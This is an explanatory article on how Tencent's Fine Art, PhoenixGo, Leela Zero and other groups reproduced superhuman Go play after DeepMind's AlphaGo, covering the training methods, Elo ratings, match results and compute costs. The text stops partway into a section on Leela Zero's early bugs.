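# How other groups reproduced superhuman Go after AlphaGo: Fine Art, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and KataGo

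## What DeepMind built and what it published

DeepMind, a London artificial intelligence laboratory owned by Google, built AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the South Korean winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. Within about three years, several other groups also had superhuman Go programs, meaning programs that are reliably stronger than the best human players in ordinary even games, though they can still lose or have weaknesses. The Chinese company Tencent built Fine Art, volunteers built Leela Zero, and a Facebook research team built ELF OpenGo. The last was KataGo, largely the work of one programmer, which needed about a fiftieth of the computation of a comparable earlier run. All of these groups used methods that DeepMind had published.

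### Go and how to measure strength at it

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move, but a player captures an opposing group by occupying every empty point next to it. The game ends when both players pass or one resigns. Under Chinese rules, which DeepMind used for its matches, players score a point for every intersection they occupy or surround. Black moves first, so White gets a bonus called komi, usually 7.5 points, with the half point preventing ties. Black normally needs 185 of the 361 intersections to win.

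Go has too many possible games for a program to search them all. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) estimates about 250 legal moves per position and about 150 moves per game, which makes roughly $250^{150}$, or $10^{360}$, possible sequences. The same calculation for chess gives around $10^{123}$. That is also too many to search, but chess programs can look a limited distance ahead and then score the position with a hand-written formula. Nobody had found a good formula for Go. The strongest programs before AlphaGo played many fast, partly random games from a position to the end and averaged the results, and they reached strong amateur level.

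Programmers compare Go programs on the Elo scale, where a given difference in points corresponds to a given expected score. If players A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, then

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

For a gap of 200 points, the exponent is −0.5 and $10^{-0.5}$ is about 0.316, so A's chance of winning is 1/1.316, or 76%. (The formula printed in DeepMind's 2017 paper has $e$ in place of 10, which would give 62%, but the paper's example of 75% for 200 points fits base ten.) Conversely, a match score of 89 to 11 implies a gap of about 363 points.

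A lopsided score gives only a rough estimate of the gap in strength between two players. In 2016 AlphaGo, running on one machine, won 494 of 495 games against other programs. If those games had all been against a single opponent, the score would imply a gap of about 1,080 Elo points, and one more loss would have cut that to about 960. Go players traditionally measure large gaps by how many handicap stones the weaker player must place before the game starts to make it even. By tradition one stone is worth about one amateur rank, which Silver and colleagues equated with some 230 Elo points. Games without a handicap hardly distinguished Crazy Stone, Zen and Pachi, three of the best programs of the day, but when AlphaGo gave them four stones, it won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone, 86% against Zen and 99% against Pachi.

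Elo ratings also depend on the pool of players used to calculate them. If a laboratory tests each new version only against its predecessor, the ratings rise too fast. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) explained that the rating goes up whenever a version beats the one just before it, regardless of how it would do against older versions, and that adding more intermediate versions raises the total further. DeepMind limited this inflation in its 2017 ratings by including games against human professionals in the calculation. Ratings also depend on hardware and thinking time. AlphaGo on 176 GPUs (graphics processors, which also run neural networks quickly) won 77% of its games against AlphaGo on eight.

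### Two networks and a search

AlphaGo replaced hand-written Go knowledge with two neural networks. The policy network assigns a probability to each legal move in a position, so the search can ignore most of the roughly 250 moves typically available. The value network gives a single number estimating who will win from a position, so the search can stop long before the end of the game.

DeepMind first trained the policy network on 30 million positions from an online Go server, until it predicted the human expert's move 57% of the time in games it had not seen. A copy of the network then improved through self-play, in which the program plays against itself to produce training data. After each game, training adjusted the network's weights, the learned numbers inside it, to make the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely.

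The value network was harder to train. When trained on complete human games, it memorised them. Consecutive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share the same result, so the network could learn to recognise the game instead of judging the position. Its error was 0.37 on new games, about twice the 0.19 on its training games. DeepMind fixed this by generating 30 million self-play games, far more than human players could have supplied at the required quality, and taking one position from each. The error was then 0.234 on new games and 0.226 on the training games.

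Monte Carlo tree search, or MCTS, ties the networks together. It builds a tree of possible continuations one playout at a time. (DeepMind's papers call a playout a "simulation".) Each playout starts at the current position and walks down the tree, and at every position $s$ on the way it picks the move $a$ with the highest total of two numbers, $Q(s,a) + U(s,a)$. $Q$ is the average value of everything the search has so far found behind that move. $U$ is a bonus for moves that the policy network likes and the search has not yet looked at much:

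$$U(s,a) = c_{\text{puct}} \, P(s,a) \, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

Here $P$ is the policy network's probability for the move, $N$ counts visits, and $c_{\text{puct}}$ is a constant that controls how much the search explores.

For example, suppose the constant is 1.5 and the search has visited a position 100 times. Move A has a probability of 0.40, 60 visits and an average value of 0.20. Move B has a probability of 0.10, 3 visits and an average value of 0.10. A's bonus is about 0.10, for a total of 0.30. B's bonus is 0.375, for a total of 0.475, so the next playout goes to B even though A has the higher average value. If B's average stays at 0.10, four more visits shrink its bonus enough for the search to return to A. If B turns out to be good, its average rises and the search keeps visiting it.

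When the walk reaches a position not yet in the tree, the program adds it, evaluates it, and updates every average along the path with the resulting value. The 2016 version evaluated a new position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one fast game played to the end. DeepMind later dropped those fast games. Once the playouts run out, the program plays the move with the most visits.

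### One cycle of the AlphaGo Zero recipe

The other groups mostly worked from AlphaGo Zero, a later program that learned without human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, described it in October 2017. Its single network outputs move probabilities $p$ and a value $v$, and its only input is the stones on the board over the last eight positions and the colour to move. The network is a stack of nearly identical units called blocks, and each layer in a block computes 256 channels, or feature maps of the whole board. The number of blocks sets the network's depth and the number of channels sets its width, and together they largely determine how much computation it takes to evaluate a position. DeepMind trained one network of 20 blocks and another of 40, each from random weights.

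Training starts with self-play, in which the best network so far plays both sides of a game. It searches each move with 1,600 playouts, which took DeepMind about 0.4 seconds. The program converts the search's visit counts $N(s,a)$ into move probabilities, $\pi_a \propto N(s,a)^{1/\tau}$. For the first 30 moves the "temperature" $\tau$ is 1, and the program picks moves in proportion to their visits to vary the games. After that it plays the most visited move. It also adds random noise, with a weight of one quarter, to the network's move probabilities at the root of the tree, so that every legal move has some chance of being searched. The program resigns hopeless games to save computation, but plays one game in ten to the end to check that fewer than 5% of its resignations are in games it could have won.

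For every move of the game, the program stores the position $s$, the search probabilities $\pi$, and the result $z$, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost.

Training then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce a loss function over those records:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top} \log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the winner. If the network gave a position 0.2 and the player to move won, the term is $(1 - 0.2)^2 = 0.64$. The middle term penalises move probabilities that differ from those from the search. If the search put 70% of its visits on a move to which the network gave 10%, that move adds about 1.6 to the loss, and raising the network's probability to 70% would cut this to 0.25. The last term, with $c = 0.0001$, keeps the weights small to discourage memorising. Each training step uses 2,048 positions drawn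 at random from the most recent 500,000 games.

Every 1,000 steps, the process saves a new network, which plays 400 games against the current best. If the new network wins more than 55% of them, it takes over generating self-play games, in batches of 25,000. A 55% score corresponds to a gain of about 35 Elo points. A new network of equal strength would pass this test by luck about one time in fifty.

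The cycle improves the network because the network plays far better with search than without it. The finished 40-block network had a rating of 3,055 when it played its most probable move without searching, and 5,185 when it searched for five seconds. Training brings the network's first guesses closer to the search results, so the next search starts from better guesses. Training also fits the network's value estimates to the game results, which are decided by the rules of Go and not by the network's own estimates.

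The 20-block run lasted three days and included 4.9 million self-play games and 700,000 training steps. That works out to 700 candidate networks and about 280,000 test games, equal to about 6% of the number of self-play games.

### From Fan Hui to AlphaZero

DeepMind built its programs in quick succession, and the names now used for the earlier versions come from Silver and colleagues. The hardware column shows what each program ran on when playing. Training the later programs took far more hardware. TPUs are Google's own processors for neural networks.

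| Program | Date | Hardware in play | Main result | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 176 GPUs | 5–0 against Fan Hui, European champion | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 48 TPUs | 4–1 against Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | January and May 2017 | 4 TPUs | 60–0 online against top professionals; 3–0 against Ke Jie | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 20 blocks | October 2017 | 4 TPUs | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee | – |
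| AlphaGo Zero, 40 blocks | October 2017 | 4 TPUs | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master | 5,185 |
| AlphaZero | December 2017 | 4 TPUs | 60–40 against AlphaGo Zero, 20 blocks | – |

DeepMind did not always disclose its work right away. It beat Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional, in October 2015 but kept the result quiet until its paper came out in late January 2016. No program had previously beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap. Master played its 60 online games under a pseudonym around New Year 2017, and DeepMind confirmed only at the end that the account was its own. That May, Master played Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, at a summit in Wuzhen, China, and won all three games, The Outline reported. DeepMind published no technical description of the versions that beat Lee Sedol and Ke Jie until the AlphaGo Zero paper, which covers each in a paragraph.

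At Wuzhen, DeepMind also said that AlphaGo Lee was three handicap stones stronger than AlphaGo Fan, and that Master was three stones stronger than AlphaGo Lee. In the table's Elo ratings, those differences are 595 and 1,119 points. A handicap stone therefore does not correspond to a fixed number of Elo points at this level, and the figure of 230 points per amateur rank does not apply.

AlphaZero, described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), applied nearly the same recipe to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. It halved the search in training to 800 playouts per move. It also dropped the 400-game test, instead updating a single network continually and always using the latest weights for self-play. DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to generate games and 64 newer ones to train the network. The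 Go run took 34 hours and 21 million games, and AlphaZero overtook AlphaGo Lee after eight hours. Tian and colleagues later reported that AlphaZero took eight hours to match the three-day AlphaGo Zero, a much stronger opponent than AlphaGo Lee.

A year later, Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported different figures in the journal version, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. AlphaZero used 16 training TPUs, trained on Go for 13 days, and took 30 hours to pass AlphaGo Lee. Self-play still used 5,000 TPUs, and the score against the 20-block AlphaGo Zero was again close to 60%. The training times in the two versions differ by a factor of nine, so AlphaZero's training figures for Go are ambiguous unless the version is named.

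### What DeepMind released and what it kept

Hassabis and Silver (2017) announced AlphaGo's retirement from match play in *AlphaGo's next move*. They promised one more paper and hoped that other developers would "pick up the baton" and use it to build strong Go programs. The American Go Association reported that DeepMind had no plan to release AlphaGo itself widely, but that Demis Hassabis, who led the company, was happy for others to use the research.

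The papers were DeepMind's main release, and they are detailed. The AlphaGo Zero paper includes the loss function, the layers of the network, the learning rates and the rules for accepting a new network. DeepMind also published fifty full-length games of AlphaGo against itself after the Wuzhen summit, and released more games, from several stages of training, with the AlphaGo Zero paper. In December 2017 it added an online teaching tool with Master's estimates of the chance of winning for about 6,000 opening sequences.

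DeepMind did not release the code or the weights. Other groups had to write and debug the whole system themselves. Because they had no weights, they also could not run AlphaGo, test it for weaknesses, or start training from where it had stopped, so they had to pay for a full training run. DeepMind also kept private nearly all the self-play games from the two AlphaGo Zero runs, the short one of 4.9 million games and the long one of 29 million. The AlphaGo Zero paper's data statement points only to two public collections of human games. The download list attached to the announcement *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) has papers, chess games and shogi games, but no Go games. The AlphaZero journal paper also discloses three patent applications.

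Even the detailed papers had holes. When the Facebook team rebuilt the system, Tian and colleagues listed its settings in an appendix next to DeepMind's and put a question mark wherever the papers were ambiguous or silent:

| Setting | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | ELF OpenGo's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search constant $c_{\text{puct}}$ | not given | not given | 1.5 |
| Virtual loss | not given | not given | 1.0 |
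| Games kept for training | 500,000 | not given | 500,000 |
| Self-play hardware | not given | 5,000 TPUs | 2,000 GPUs |

If the constant $c_{\text{puct}}$ in the search formula above is too low, the search neglects moves it has not tried, and if it is too high, the search covers too many moves to look far ahead. When many playouts run at once, virtual loss temporarily marks down the path one playout is exploring so that the others explore different paths. The missing hardware figure does not affect how the program works, but without it the total cost of AlphaGo Zero could only be guessed. Tian and colleagues found one further ambiguity, which is not in their table. The AlphaGo Zero paper says that the temperature drops after move 30 when the program chooses its moves, but does not specify whether the probabilities stored for training change in the same way. Tian's team kept the temperature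 at 1 throughout.

DeepMind closed some of these gaps in December 2018, eight months after Facebook's first superhuman network, when it published pseudocode (an outline of a program that does not run as it stands) with the journal version of AlphaZero. In the copy that GitHub user erenon posted as *Pseudo code of Alpha Zero* (2018), AlphaZero trains on the latest 1,000,000 games, twice as many as Facebook had assumed. The search constant starts at 1.25 and grows slowly with the number of visits, reaching only about 1.29 after 800 playouts. It may not be directly comparable with Facebook's 1.5, because the pseudocode seems to score positions from 0 to 1 where the papers use −1 to +1, and the same constant means more exploration on the narrower range. Facebook had guessed the temperature correctly, as the pseudocode stores plain visit proportions for every move. Go training starts at a learning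 rate of 0.02, where the preprint had given 0.2 for all three games, so a group that followed the preprint would have begun with steps ten times too large. The pseudocode omits virtual loss because it runs playouts one at a time, and it does not cover the hardware behind AlphaGo Zero.

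## Fine Art and the other company programs

Tencent, which runs the messaging app WeChat, built its Go program Fine Art (Jueyi in Chinese) by following DeepMind's first AlphaGo paper. Fine Art could beat a professional by August 2016, nearly fourteen months before DeepMind published the AlphaGo Zero method. Most of the public information about how Tencent built it comes from an interview with the team's leader, Liu Yongsheng, by the technology news site Synced (2017).

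### From first demo to professional level

On 28 January 2016, as DeepMind was announcing its win over Fan Hui, the Tencent vice president Yao Xing messaged Liu to ask whether he felt confident about building a Go program, and suggested starting with chess if he didn't. Liu knew little about the subject and spent the Chinese New Year holiday reading up on it. His first demo ran on 4 March and played at about 5 kyu, the level of an intermediate amateur. Tencent made the project official at the end of March, and by the end of June the program had passed amateur 6 dan, an advanced rank. It then began playing under pseudonyms on Fox Go, Tencent's online Go server, and beat its first professional there on 23 August. In November it started playing as Fine Art, and a day later it beat the world champion Jiang Weijie.

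The team had 13 people. About half worked on the algorithm and half on applying it, and some knew nothing about Go. Liu said the overall architecture "more or less follows" the 2016 AlphaGo paper, with the same two networks, tree search and mix of human and self-play games. He said the team had also made the value network more accurate and found ways to generate better self-play data, which helped Fine Art in capturing races, where two groups each try to capture the other first. He did not give enough detail for anyone else to try these methods.

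Tencent's publicity emphasized Fine Art's games against professionals. When Synced asked whether this meant that people had written rules into the program, Liu said no. The professionals helped with testing. Once Fine Art could beat everyone in the office, the team struggled to measure its strength or find its mistakes, so strong players reviewed its games for problems. Tencent hired Luo Xihe, a 9-dan professional, as a training partner. Many other professionals already played on the Fox Go server, which gave Tencent a steady supply of outside opponents and a useful check against inflated ratings.

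Much less is public about the hardware. Liu said that Fine Art had single-machine and distributed versions, that they were close in strength, and that the distributed one used fewer resources than DeepMind had published. Fine Art therefore presumably played on fewer than AlphaGo's 176 GPUs. Liu gave no figures for the training, which ran on Tencent's cloud. Go players discussing *Games from 10th UEC Cup* on the forum Life in 19x19 could not find out what Fine Art ran on either. One poster repeated a cost of ten billion yen from a machine-translated tweet, but added a question mark.

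### Results before AlphaGo Zero

Fine Art made its international debut on 18 and 19 March 2017 at the Computer Go UEC Cup, an annual contest between programs in Tokyo. According to China Daily's *Chinese AI wins computer Go tournament* (2017), it won all 11 of its games in a field of 30 and beat the runner-up, Japan's DeepZenGo, twice. Liu said both of those games were level for the first hundred moves. Yu (2017) reported that the organisers had also invited AlphaGo but DeepMind declined, so the result showed only that Fine Art was ahead of the other programs that followed AlphaGo. A week later, Fine Art and DeepZenGo each won an exhibition game against Ichiriki Ryo, a Japanese 7-dan professional.

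By then Fine Art had also played more than 500 online games against over 100 well-known players. As of 9 March, it had won 388 of 509 games according to China Daily, or 406 of 534 according to Synced. Both totals give a win rate of 76%, which corresponds to a lead of about 200 Elo points over its opponents, but Tencent was improving the program throughout those months, so the average does not describe any one version.

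Fine Art's games against Ke Jie show how much the program changed. In *Ke Jie vs Fine Art*, a thread on the same forum, Amtiskaw (2017) collected 21 of them from the server. Another poster counted roughly 7–1 in Ke's favour up to 10 February 2017, and 13–0 in Fine Art's favour from 14 February. A player would win 13 straight games against an equal opponent about once in 8,000 tries, so the change was almost certainly not luck. The most likely explanation is an update to the program. (China Daily also counted 21 games but credited Fine Art with 16 wins rather than 14, so the two tallies may cover different games.) Synced also dated a change to 14 February, after which Fine Art won about 90% of its games against national and world champions. That win rate corresponds to a lead of about 380 Elo points, but the games were fast, at 30 seconds a move according to a player quoted in Amtiskaw's thread.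 Fast games favour programs because people misread complicated positions more often when they have to hurry.

Fine Art's other results from 2017 are consistent with a program that was stronger than its human opponents but could still lose. In April it lost the first game of an online match against Chinese professionals to Dang Yifei but won the match 7–1, according to posts collected in *FineArt against Chinese pros* (Bohdan, 2017). Players following *The 1st World AI Go Open 2017* recorded its upset loss to CGI, a Taiwanese program. In May Hassabis rated both Fine Art and DeepZenGo at around 9 dan, the top professional rank, and said they used techniques similar to DeepMind's, according to the American Go E-Journal.

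### After the AlphaGo Zero paper

Silver and Hassabis (2017) announced the self-taught program AlphaGo Zero on 18 October 2017. It is unclear what Fine Art took from it. Liu had described Fine Art's methods about seven months earlier, and Tencent does not seem to have published a comparable account of the later versions. A new version appeared on Fox Go on 15 November, four weeks after the AlphaGo Zero paper. DeepMind's shorter training run took three days, so Tencent could in principle have retrained by then. But another Tencent team that built a program from the paper took about three months to get it playing online. The November version may therefore have been mostly a continuation of the old one.

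Fine Art won 99 of 100 games in nine days, losing only to Ke Jie, according to kris (2017) in *FineArt on FoxGo server (almost) unbeatable*. Another poster pointed out that these were fast games. In December Fine Art won the AI Ryusei, the successor to the UEC Cup, in a field of 17 programs. It played White in the final against DeepZenGo, which resigned after 248 moves, according to the Go journalist Power.

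In January 2018 Fine Art began giving professionals two handicap stones. On 17 January it beat Ke Jie at this handicap in 77 moves. By then the latest version, a week old, had won 30 of 34 such games against professionals, according to the International Go Federation's *Two stones! Fine Art defeated Ke Jie 9P after giving two stones*. Ke conceded that Fine Art was his equal even when it gave him two stones.

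The handicap was smaller than it sounds, at least in Ke's game, because he took two stones but still gave komi, according to a poster in *The Reign of Ke Jie*. White normally receives no komi in a handicap game, or only half a point. If 7 points of komi exactly offset the advantage of moving first, losing the turn changes a 7-point lead into a 7-point deficit, so a whole move is worth roughly 14 points. Two stones without komi then put Black about 21 points ahead, or one and a half moves. Giving 7.5 points of komi cuts that lead by about a third, to about 13.5 points, or one move.

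The same poster added that Ke had won a rematch on two stones in even fewer moves, and that neither game was high quality because misreadings had led to early resignations. Ke's state of mind may also have mattered. In comments translated in that thread, he said he worried throughout his games against programs and felt beaten before they began.

It is unclear whether White received komi in the other 33 games or in most of Fine Art's earlier handicap games. Fine Art had been giving handicap stones online since at least July 2017, when a poster in *FineArt playing on Fox with 2-4 Handicaps* (2017) tallied the results of two accounts. The October figures below come from a count in kris's thread.

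| Date | Opponents | Stones given | Fine Art's result | Komi for White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | Fox 9-dan players | 2 to 4 | 87 wins in 121 games | unclear |
| October 2017 | Fox 9-dan players | 2 | 78 wins in 100 | unclear |
| October 2017 | Fox 9-dan players | 3 | 65 wins in 100 | unclear |
| October 2017 | Fox 9-dan players | 4 | 22 wins in 50 | unclear |
| January 2018 | Professionals | 2 | 30 wins in 34 | yes against Ke Jie, otherwise unclear |
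| November 2018 | Li Qincheng | 2 | loss | yes, according to one poster |

The October games are probably the best evidence of how strong Fine Art was without the methods in the AlphaGo Zero paper, which came out that month and left Tencent little or no time to build on it. Fine Art won 78% of the October games while giving two stones, and it would have won far more often without the handicap. Most of the games gave each player 20 to 60 minutes plus extra time, so they were not blitz games. The evidence is limited because 9 dan here is a server rank, which top professionals share with weaker players. Still, together with the 13 straight wins over Ke and the 7–1 match in April, these games make it likely that Fine Art was already superhuman by October 2017, using the older method.

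The January series does not clearly show a further jump. Thirty wins in 34 games is 88%, compared with 78% in October, and samples this small could easily differ that much by chance. But the January opponents were probably stronger on average, which would hide some improvement.

Li Qincheng, a 9-dan professional, beat Ke Jie in Tencent's own tournament and then beat Fine Art in an exhibition game on 21 November 2018, taking two stones. Uberdude (2018), in *Li Qincheng beats FineArt taking 2 stones in TWT*, thought Li had won convincingly by steering the game into an early fight with a clear goal, which a person could read out accurately, so Fine Art never reached the quieter positions where its better judgement would have let it catch up. Another poster in the thread said that Li, like Ke, had still given 7.5 points of komi. Uberdude warned against concluding much from one game, but also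 suggested that a top professional playing for serious money is a harder opponent than the average professional on Fox Go. This difference also applies to the 30 wins in 34 games.

### What outsiders can check

Anyone can replay many of Fine Art's games, recount the results or use a later program to look for mistakes. The Igo & Shogi Channel, the main sponsor of the AI Ryusei, posted the tournament's games for download, and forum members posted many of the online games. It is much harder to find out which version played which game, on what hardware, or how Tencent chose the games it publicised. As with AlphaGo, outsiders cannot test the program for weaknesses, or remove one component and retrain it to find out which of Liu's improvements mattered.

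In 2017, Yao and Liu promised to publish the technical details in academic papers. When a forum member asked that July whether Fine Art's design was documented anywhere, another could only link to Synced's interview. No paper comparable to the later ones on ELF OpenGo and KataGo seems to have followed. Liu's word is therefore the only evidence that Fine Art needed fewer resources than AlphaGo, and it is not enough to estimate the resources the replication required.

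The Chinese national team's use of Fine Art is some evidence of the program's quality apart from its match results. *中国围棋队与人工智能“绝艺”再续新缘* (Wang, 2020) reported that Fine Art became the team's official training program on 23 April 2018 and that the Chinese Go Association extended the arrangement two years later for three more years. Jiang Weijie said that the players could no longer do without AI and used Fine Art mainly to study openings. These accounts come from supporters of the program at the renewal of a partnership, but professionals would have had little reason to study with a program weaker than themselves. Ordinary players had much less access. One amateur complained on a Tencent Cloud blog that weak players could hardly ever get Fine Art to review their games.

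### DeepZenGo, Golaxy and PhoenixGo

Yoji Ojima and Hideki Kato developed DeepZenGo in Japan. Ojima's program Zen was already one of the strongest before AlphaGo, and he added deep learning to it after DeepMind's wins. In November 2016 it lost 2–1 to the veteran champion Cho Chikun. In March 2017 it played three leading professionals at the *World Go Championship 2017*, losing to Mi Yuting and Park Junghwan and beating Iyama Yuta. Kato said that at the UEC Cup it ran on one server with four GPUs. Its two wins in six games against strong professionals fell short of superhuman play, but they show how close a small team could get with the 2016 methods and modest playing hardware.

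Golaxy, a Chinese program with funding from the investment firm NCF Group, appeared on 12 April 2018. It won 28 of 30 games against top players and then beat Ke Jie on 27 April, according to Sixth Tone's *Top Go Player Ke Jie Loses to Made-in-China AI* (2018). Its chairman, Jin Xing, said it could reach AlphaGo's level from fewer training games, but the article gave no figures to support this.

PhoenixGo is the clearest example of a company using the AlphaGo Zero method. Engineers at WeChat, which Tencent also owns, built it separately from the Fine Art team. TechNode (2018) described them as machine-translation developers using spare server power. In its own account, summarised in *How PhoenixGo Turned AlphaGo Zero into a Champion AI Using Cloud Resources*, the WeChat Backend Team reported using thousands of idle processors and thanked DeepMind for a paper that let engineers without expertise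 in Go build such a program. PhoenixGo began playing on Fox Go at the end of January 2018 and had a streak of more than 200 wins by the end of April. Its opponents ranged from top professionals to hobbyists, so it is hard to judge its strength from the streak.

On 27 and 28 April eight programs met in Fuzhou, China, for the World AI Go Tournament. According to results posted in the thread *A good chance to see LZ vs FineArt* (Vargo, 2018), Fine Art won all five of its league games, including one against PhoenixGo. PhoenixGo won four, and Leela Zero, the volunteers' program, won three. PhoenixGo then knocked out Leela Zero in the semifinal and beat Fine Art in the final, winning the first two games. This is weak evidence that PhoenixGo was the better program, because a program that had lost one game to an equal opponent would still win the next two a quarter of the time. Two months later,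 Fine Art won all seven of its games in the preliminaries of a Tencent tournament and finished ahead of Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and Golaxy, according to results in *Tencent World AI Weiqi Competition*.

In May 2018 the WeChat team released PhoenixGo's playing code and the weights of a 20-block network. The team said the program played at a strong professional level on one GPU and at a superhuman level on several. Anyone with suitable hardware could test that claim or study the program's weaknesses, which was never possible with Fine Art. The team kept the training code private because it depended on Tencent's internal cloud, so outsiders could not repeat the training.

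## Leela Zero: training by volunteers

Gian-Carlo Pascutto, a Belgian programmer who had written a Go program called Leela, released the code of Leela Zero on 25 October 2017, a week after DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero. Leela Zero closely followed AlphaGo Zero's training method. Pascutto had no data centre to train it in, so he asked volunteers to run the self-play games on their own computers and send in the results.

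### The 1,700-year estimate

Five days before the release, Pascutto rebuilt AlphaGo Zero's 40-block network and timed it on a GTX 1080 Ti, a top consumer graphics card of the day. Pascutto (2017), in *Zero performance*, a thread on a mailing list for Go programmers, reported that one search of 1,600 playouts took 9.3 seconds, where DeepMind needed 0.4. DeepMind's longer run had 29 million games. Assuming 200 moves per game, the self-play alone would take one card

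$$29{,}000{,}000 \times 200 \times 9.3\ \text{s} \approx 5.4 \times 10^{10}\ \text{s} \approx 1{,}700\ \text{years}$$

Pascutto asked the list whether he had missed a factor of 100 somewhere. Another programmer found the arithmetic reasonable. A third pointed to a report that DeepMind had used thousands of TPUs, which would account for the difference. Pascutto then wrote in Leela Zero's README, the project's introductory page, that the job would take 1,700 years on commodity hardware.

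He expected about ten volunteers, who would have needed 170 years, or with a lot of luck 80, who would have needed about 20. By April 2018 about 500 were connecting every day, according to Xinhua's *One man's Go program looks to remake AlphaGo Zero* (2018). If each of them kept a GTX 1080 Ti running day and night, the 1,700 years of work for one card would take 3.4 years. Xinhua also reported that the number connected at any one moment had never been under 200. With only 200 cards, the run would take 8.5 years.

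Even that is probably too optimistic, because many volunteers had slower machines. Pascutto told Xinhua that each of AlphaZero's 5,000 TPUs was about as fast as four high-end graphics cards, and that the volunteers together were probably several hundred times slower than all the TPUs combined. If "several hundred" means 200 to 500, the volunteers supplied about as much computation as 40 to 100 high-end cards and would have needed between 17 and 43 years to repeat DeepMind's longer run.

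Leela Zero was beating professionals within five months, so most of the saving in computing time must have come from elsewhere. Some of it came from aiming for a weaker program. DeepMind's shorter run used 4.9 million games and a 20-block network, which needs about half as much computation per position as a 40-block one. By the same arithmetic, that run would take about 144 years on one card, a twelfth of the original estimate, and it still produced a program well above AlphaGo Lee. With 40 to 100 cards, it would take one and a half to three and a half years. The bigger saving came from starting with much smaller networks.

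### One cycle on home computers

A volunteer installed a small program called AutoGTP, which ran in the background until its owner closed the window. The training then went around this loop:

1. AutoGTP contacts Pascutto's server and downloads the current best network.
2. The volunteer's machine plays a self-play game with that network and uploads the training records.
3. A central machine trains a candidate network on the most recent games, usually the last 500,000.
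4. Volunteers' machines play the candidate against the current best network and report the results.
5. If the candidate passes the test, the server distributes it to everyone, and the next self-play games use it.

Self-play suits this arrangement because no game depends on any other. A machine that is ten times slower contributes a tenth as many games. If someone switches off a computer in the middle of a game, the project loses only that game. A game that arrives after its network has been replaced is still useful, because the training set mixes games from many recent networks. Uploads are also small. In the format the README describes, a position takes a few kilobytes of text before compression, so a whole game is about a megabyte at most. With the full-size network, that game would have taken a GTX 1080 Ti about half an hour to play.

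Training is much harder to spread across many computers. Each step starts from the weights the previous step produced and can change all of them, about 47 million in a 40-block network. Home computers sharing the work would have to exchange corrections for those weights at every step, and the fast machines would have to wait for the slow ones.

The training also didn't need to be split among machines. Pascutto calculated that one GTX 1080 Ti could do the 1,000 training steps between one AlphaGo Zero candidate and the next in about four and a half hours. In its shorter run, DeepMind played about 7,000 self-play games per candidate, which would take the same card about five months with the 40-block network, or about 800 times as long as the training.

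DeepMind tested each candidate network over 400 games, which would take one graphics card about eight and a half days. Leela Zero shortened this with a sequential test, which checks the score after every game and stops once the result is clear enough. According to Leela Zero's FAQ, a candidate had to show with 95% confidence that it would win 55% of its games against the current best network. DeepMind used the same 55% threshold.

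Suppose the test compares two hypotheses, that the candidate wins 55% of its games and that it wins 50%. Each win then adds $\ln(0.55/0.50) \approx 0.095$ to a running total, and each loss adds $\ln(0.45/0.50) \approx -0.105$. With a 5% risk of error in each direction, the test stops when the total reaches 2.94 or −2.94. A candidate that loses every game fails after 28 games, and one that wins 40% of its games fails after about 120 on average. Most candidates are no improvement, so stopping early on the bad ones saves many test games and gives the volunteers more time for self-play.

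### Small networks first

Within hours of Pascutto's first message, Álvaro Begué, another programmer on the list, suggested starting with a smaller network of 20 blocks and 128 channels instead of 40 and 256, which would cut the computation by a factor of about eight. Pascutto added that 400 playouts per move would probably be enough at first, for another factor of four. He also saw that the project would lose nothing by starting small as long as the server kept all the games, because they could be used later to train a bigger network.

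This works because the training records do not depend on the size of the network that produced them. A larger network can learn from a smaller one's positions, search probabilities and results, and so reach about the same strength without playing any games of its own. It skips the long early stage of near-random play, when a large network would be wasted. When the smaller network stops improving, the larger one takes over and can improve further.

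The project in fact began with networks far smaller than Begué had suggested. Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, the paper that introduced KataGo, estimated the cost of evaluating one position as proportional to the number of blocks times the square of the number of channels. By that rule, the networks compare like this:

| Blocks × channels | When Leela Zero used it | Cost per position, relative to the final size |
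|---|---|---|
| 1 × 8 | first network, 10 November 2017 | 1/41,000 |
| 5 × 64 | in use by early January 2018 | 1/128 |
| 6 × 128 | later in January 2018 | 1/27 |
| 15 × 192 | intermediate size | 1/4.7 |
| 20 × 256 | after Facebook's second network came out | 1/2 |
| 40 × 256 | final size | 1 |

The rule is crude, and graphics cards run very small networks inefficiently, so the real reductions in computing time at the top of the table were smaller. In late November 2017, 288 clients were playing 2,383 games an hour, or one game per client every seven minutes, according to a post in *Leela Zero + AutoGTP for Windows released*. A GTX 1080 Ti with the full-size network would have needed 31 minutes per game, so the average client was only about four times faster, even though its network should have needed less than a hundredth of the computation. Slow hardware probably explains much of this, since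 the client could run even on a machine without a graphics card, though not well.

57,000 games a day was still a lot for a hobby project. At that rate, the volunteers would match the 4.9 million games of DeepMind's three-day run in 86 days. Another forum member in the same thread, yoyoma, estimated that renting the machines from Amazon would cost around $1.2 million. Some volunteers used cloud computers, and the README linked to instructions for doing so on free trial accounts.

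### Early bugs

One poster in a forum thread from the week of the release, *Leela-zero project* (Isla, 2017), predicted that even experts' first few attempts to rebuild AlphaGo Zero would be worse than DeepMind's, because DeepMind had probably tried many designs and settings before the ones in the paper.

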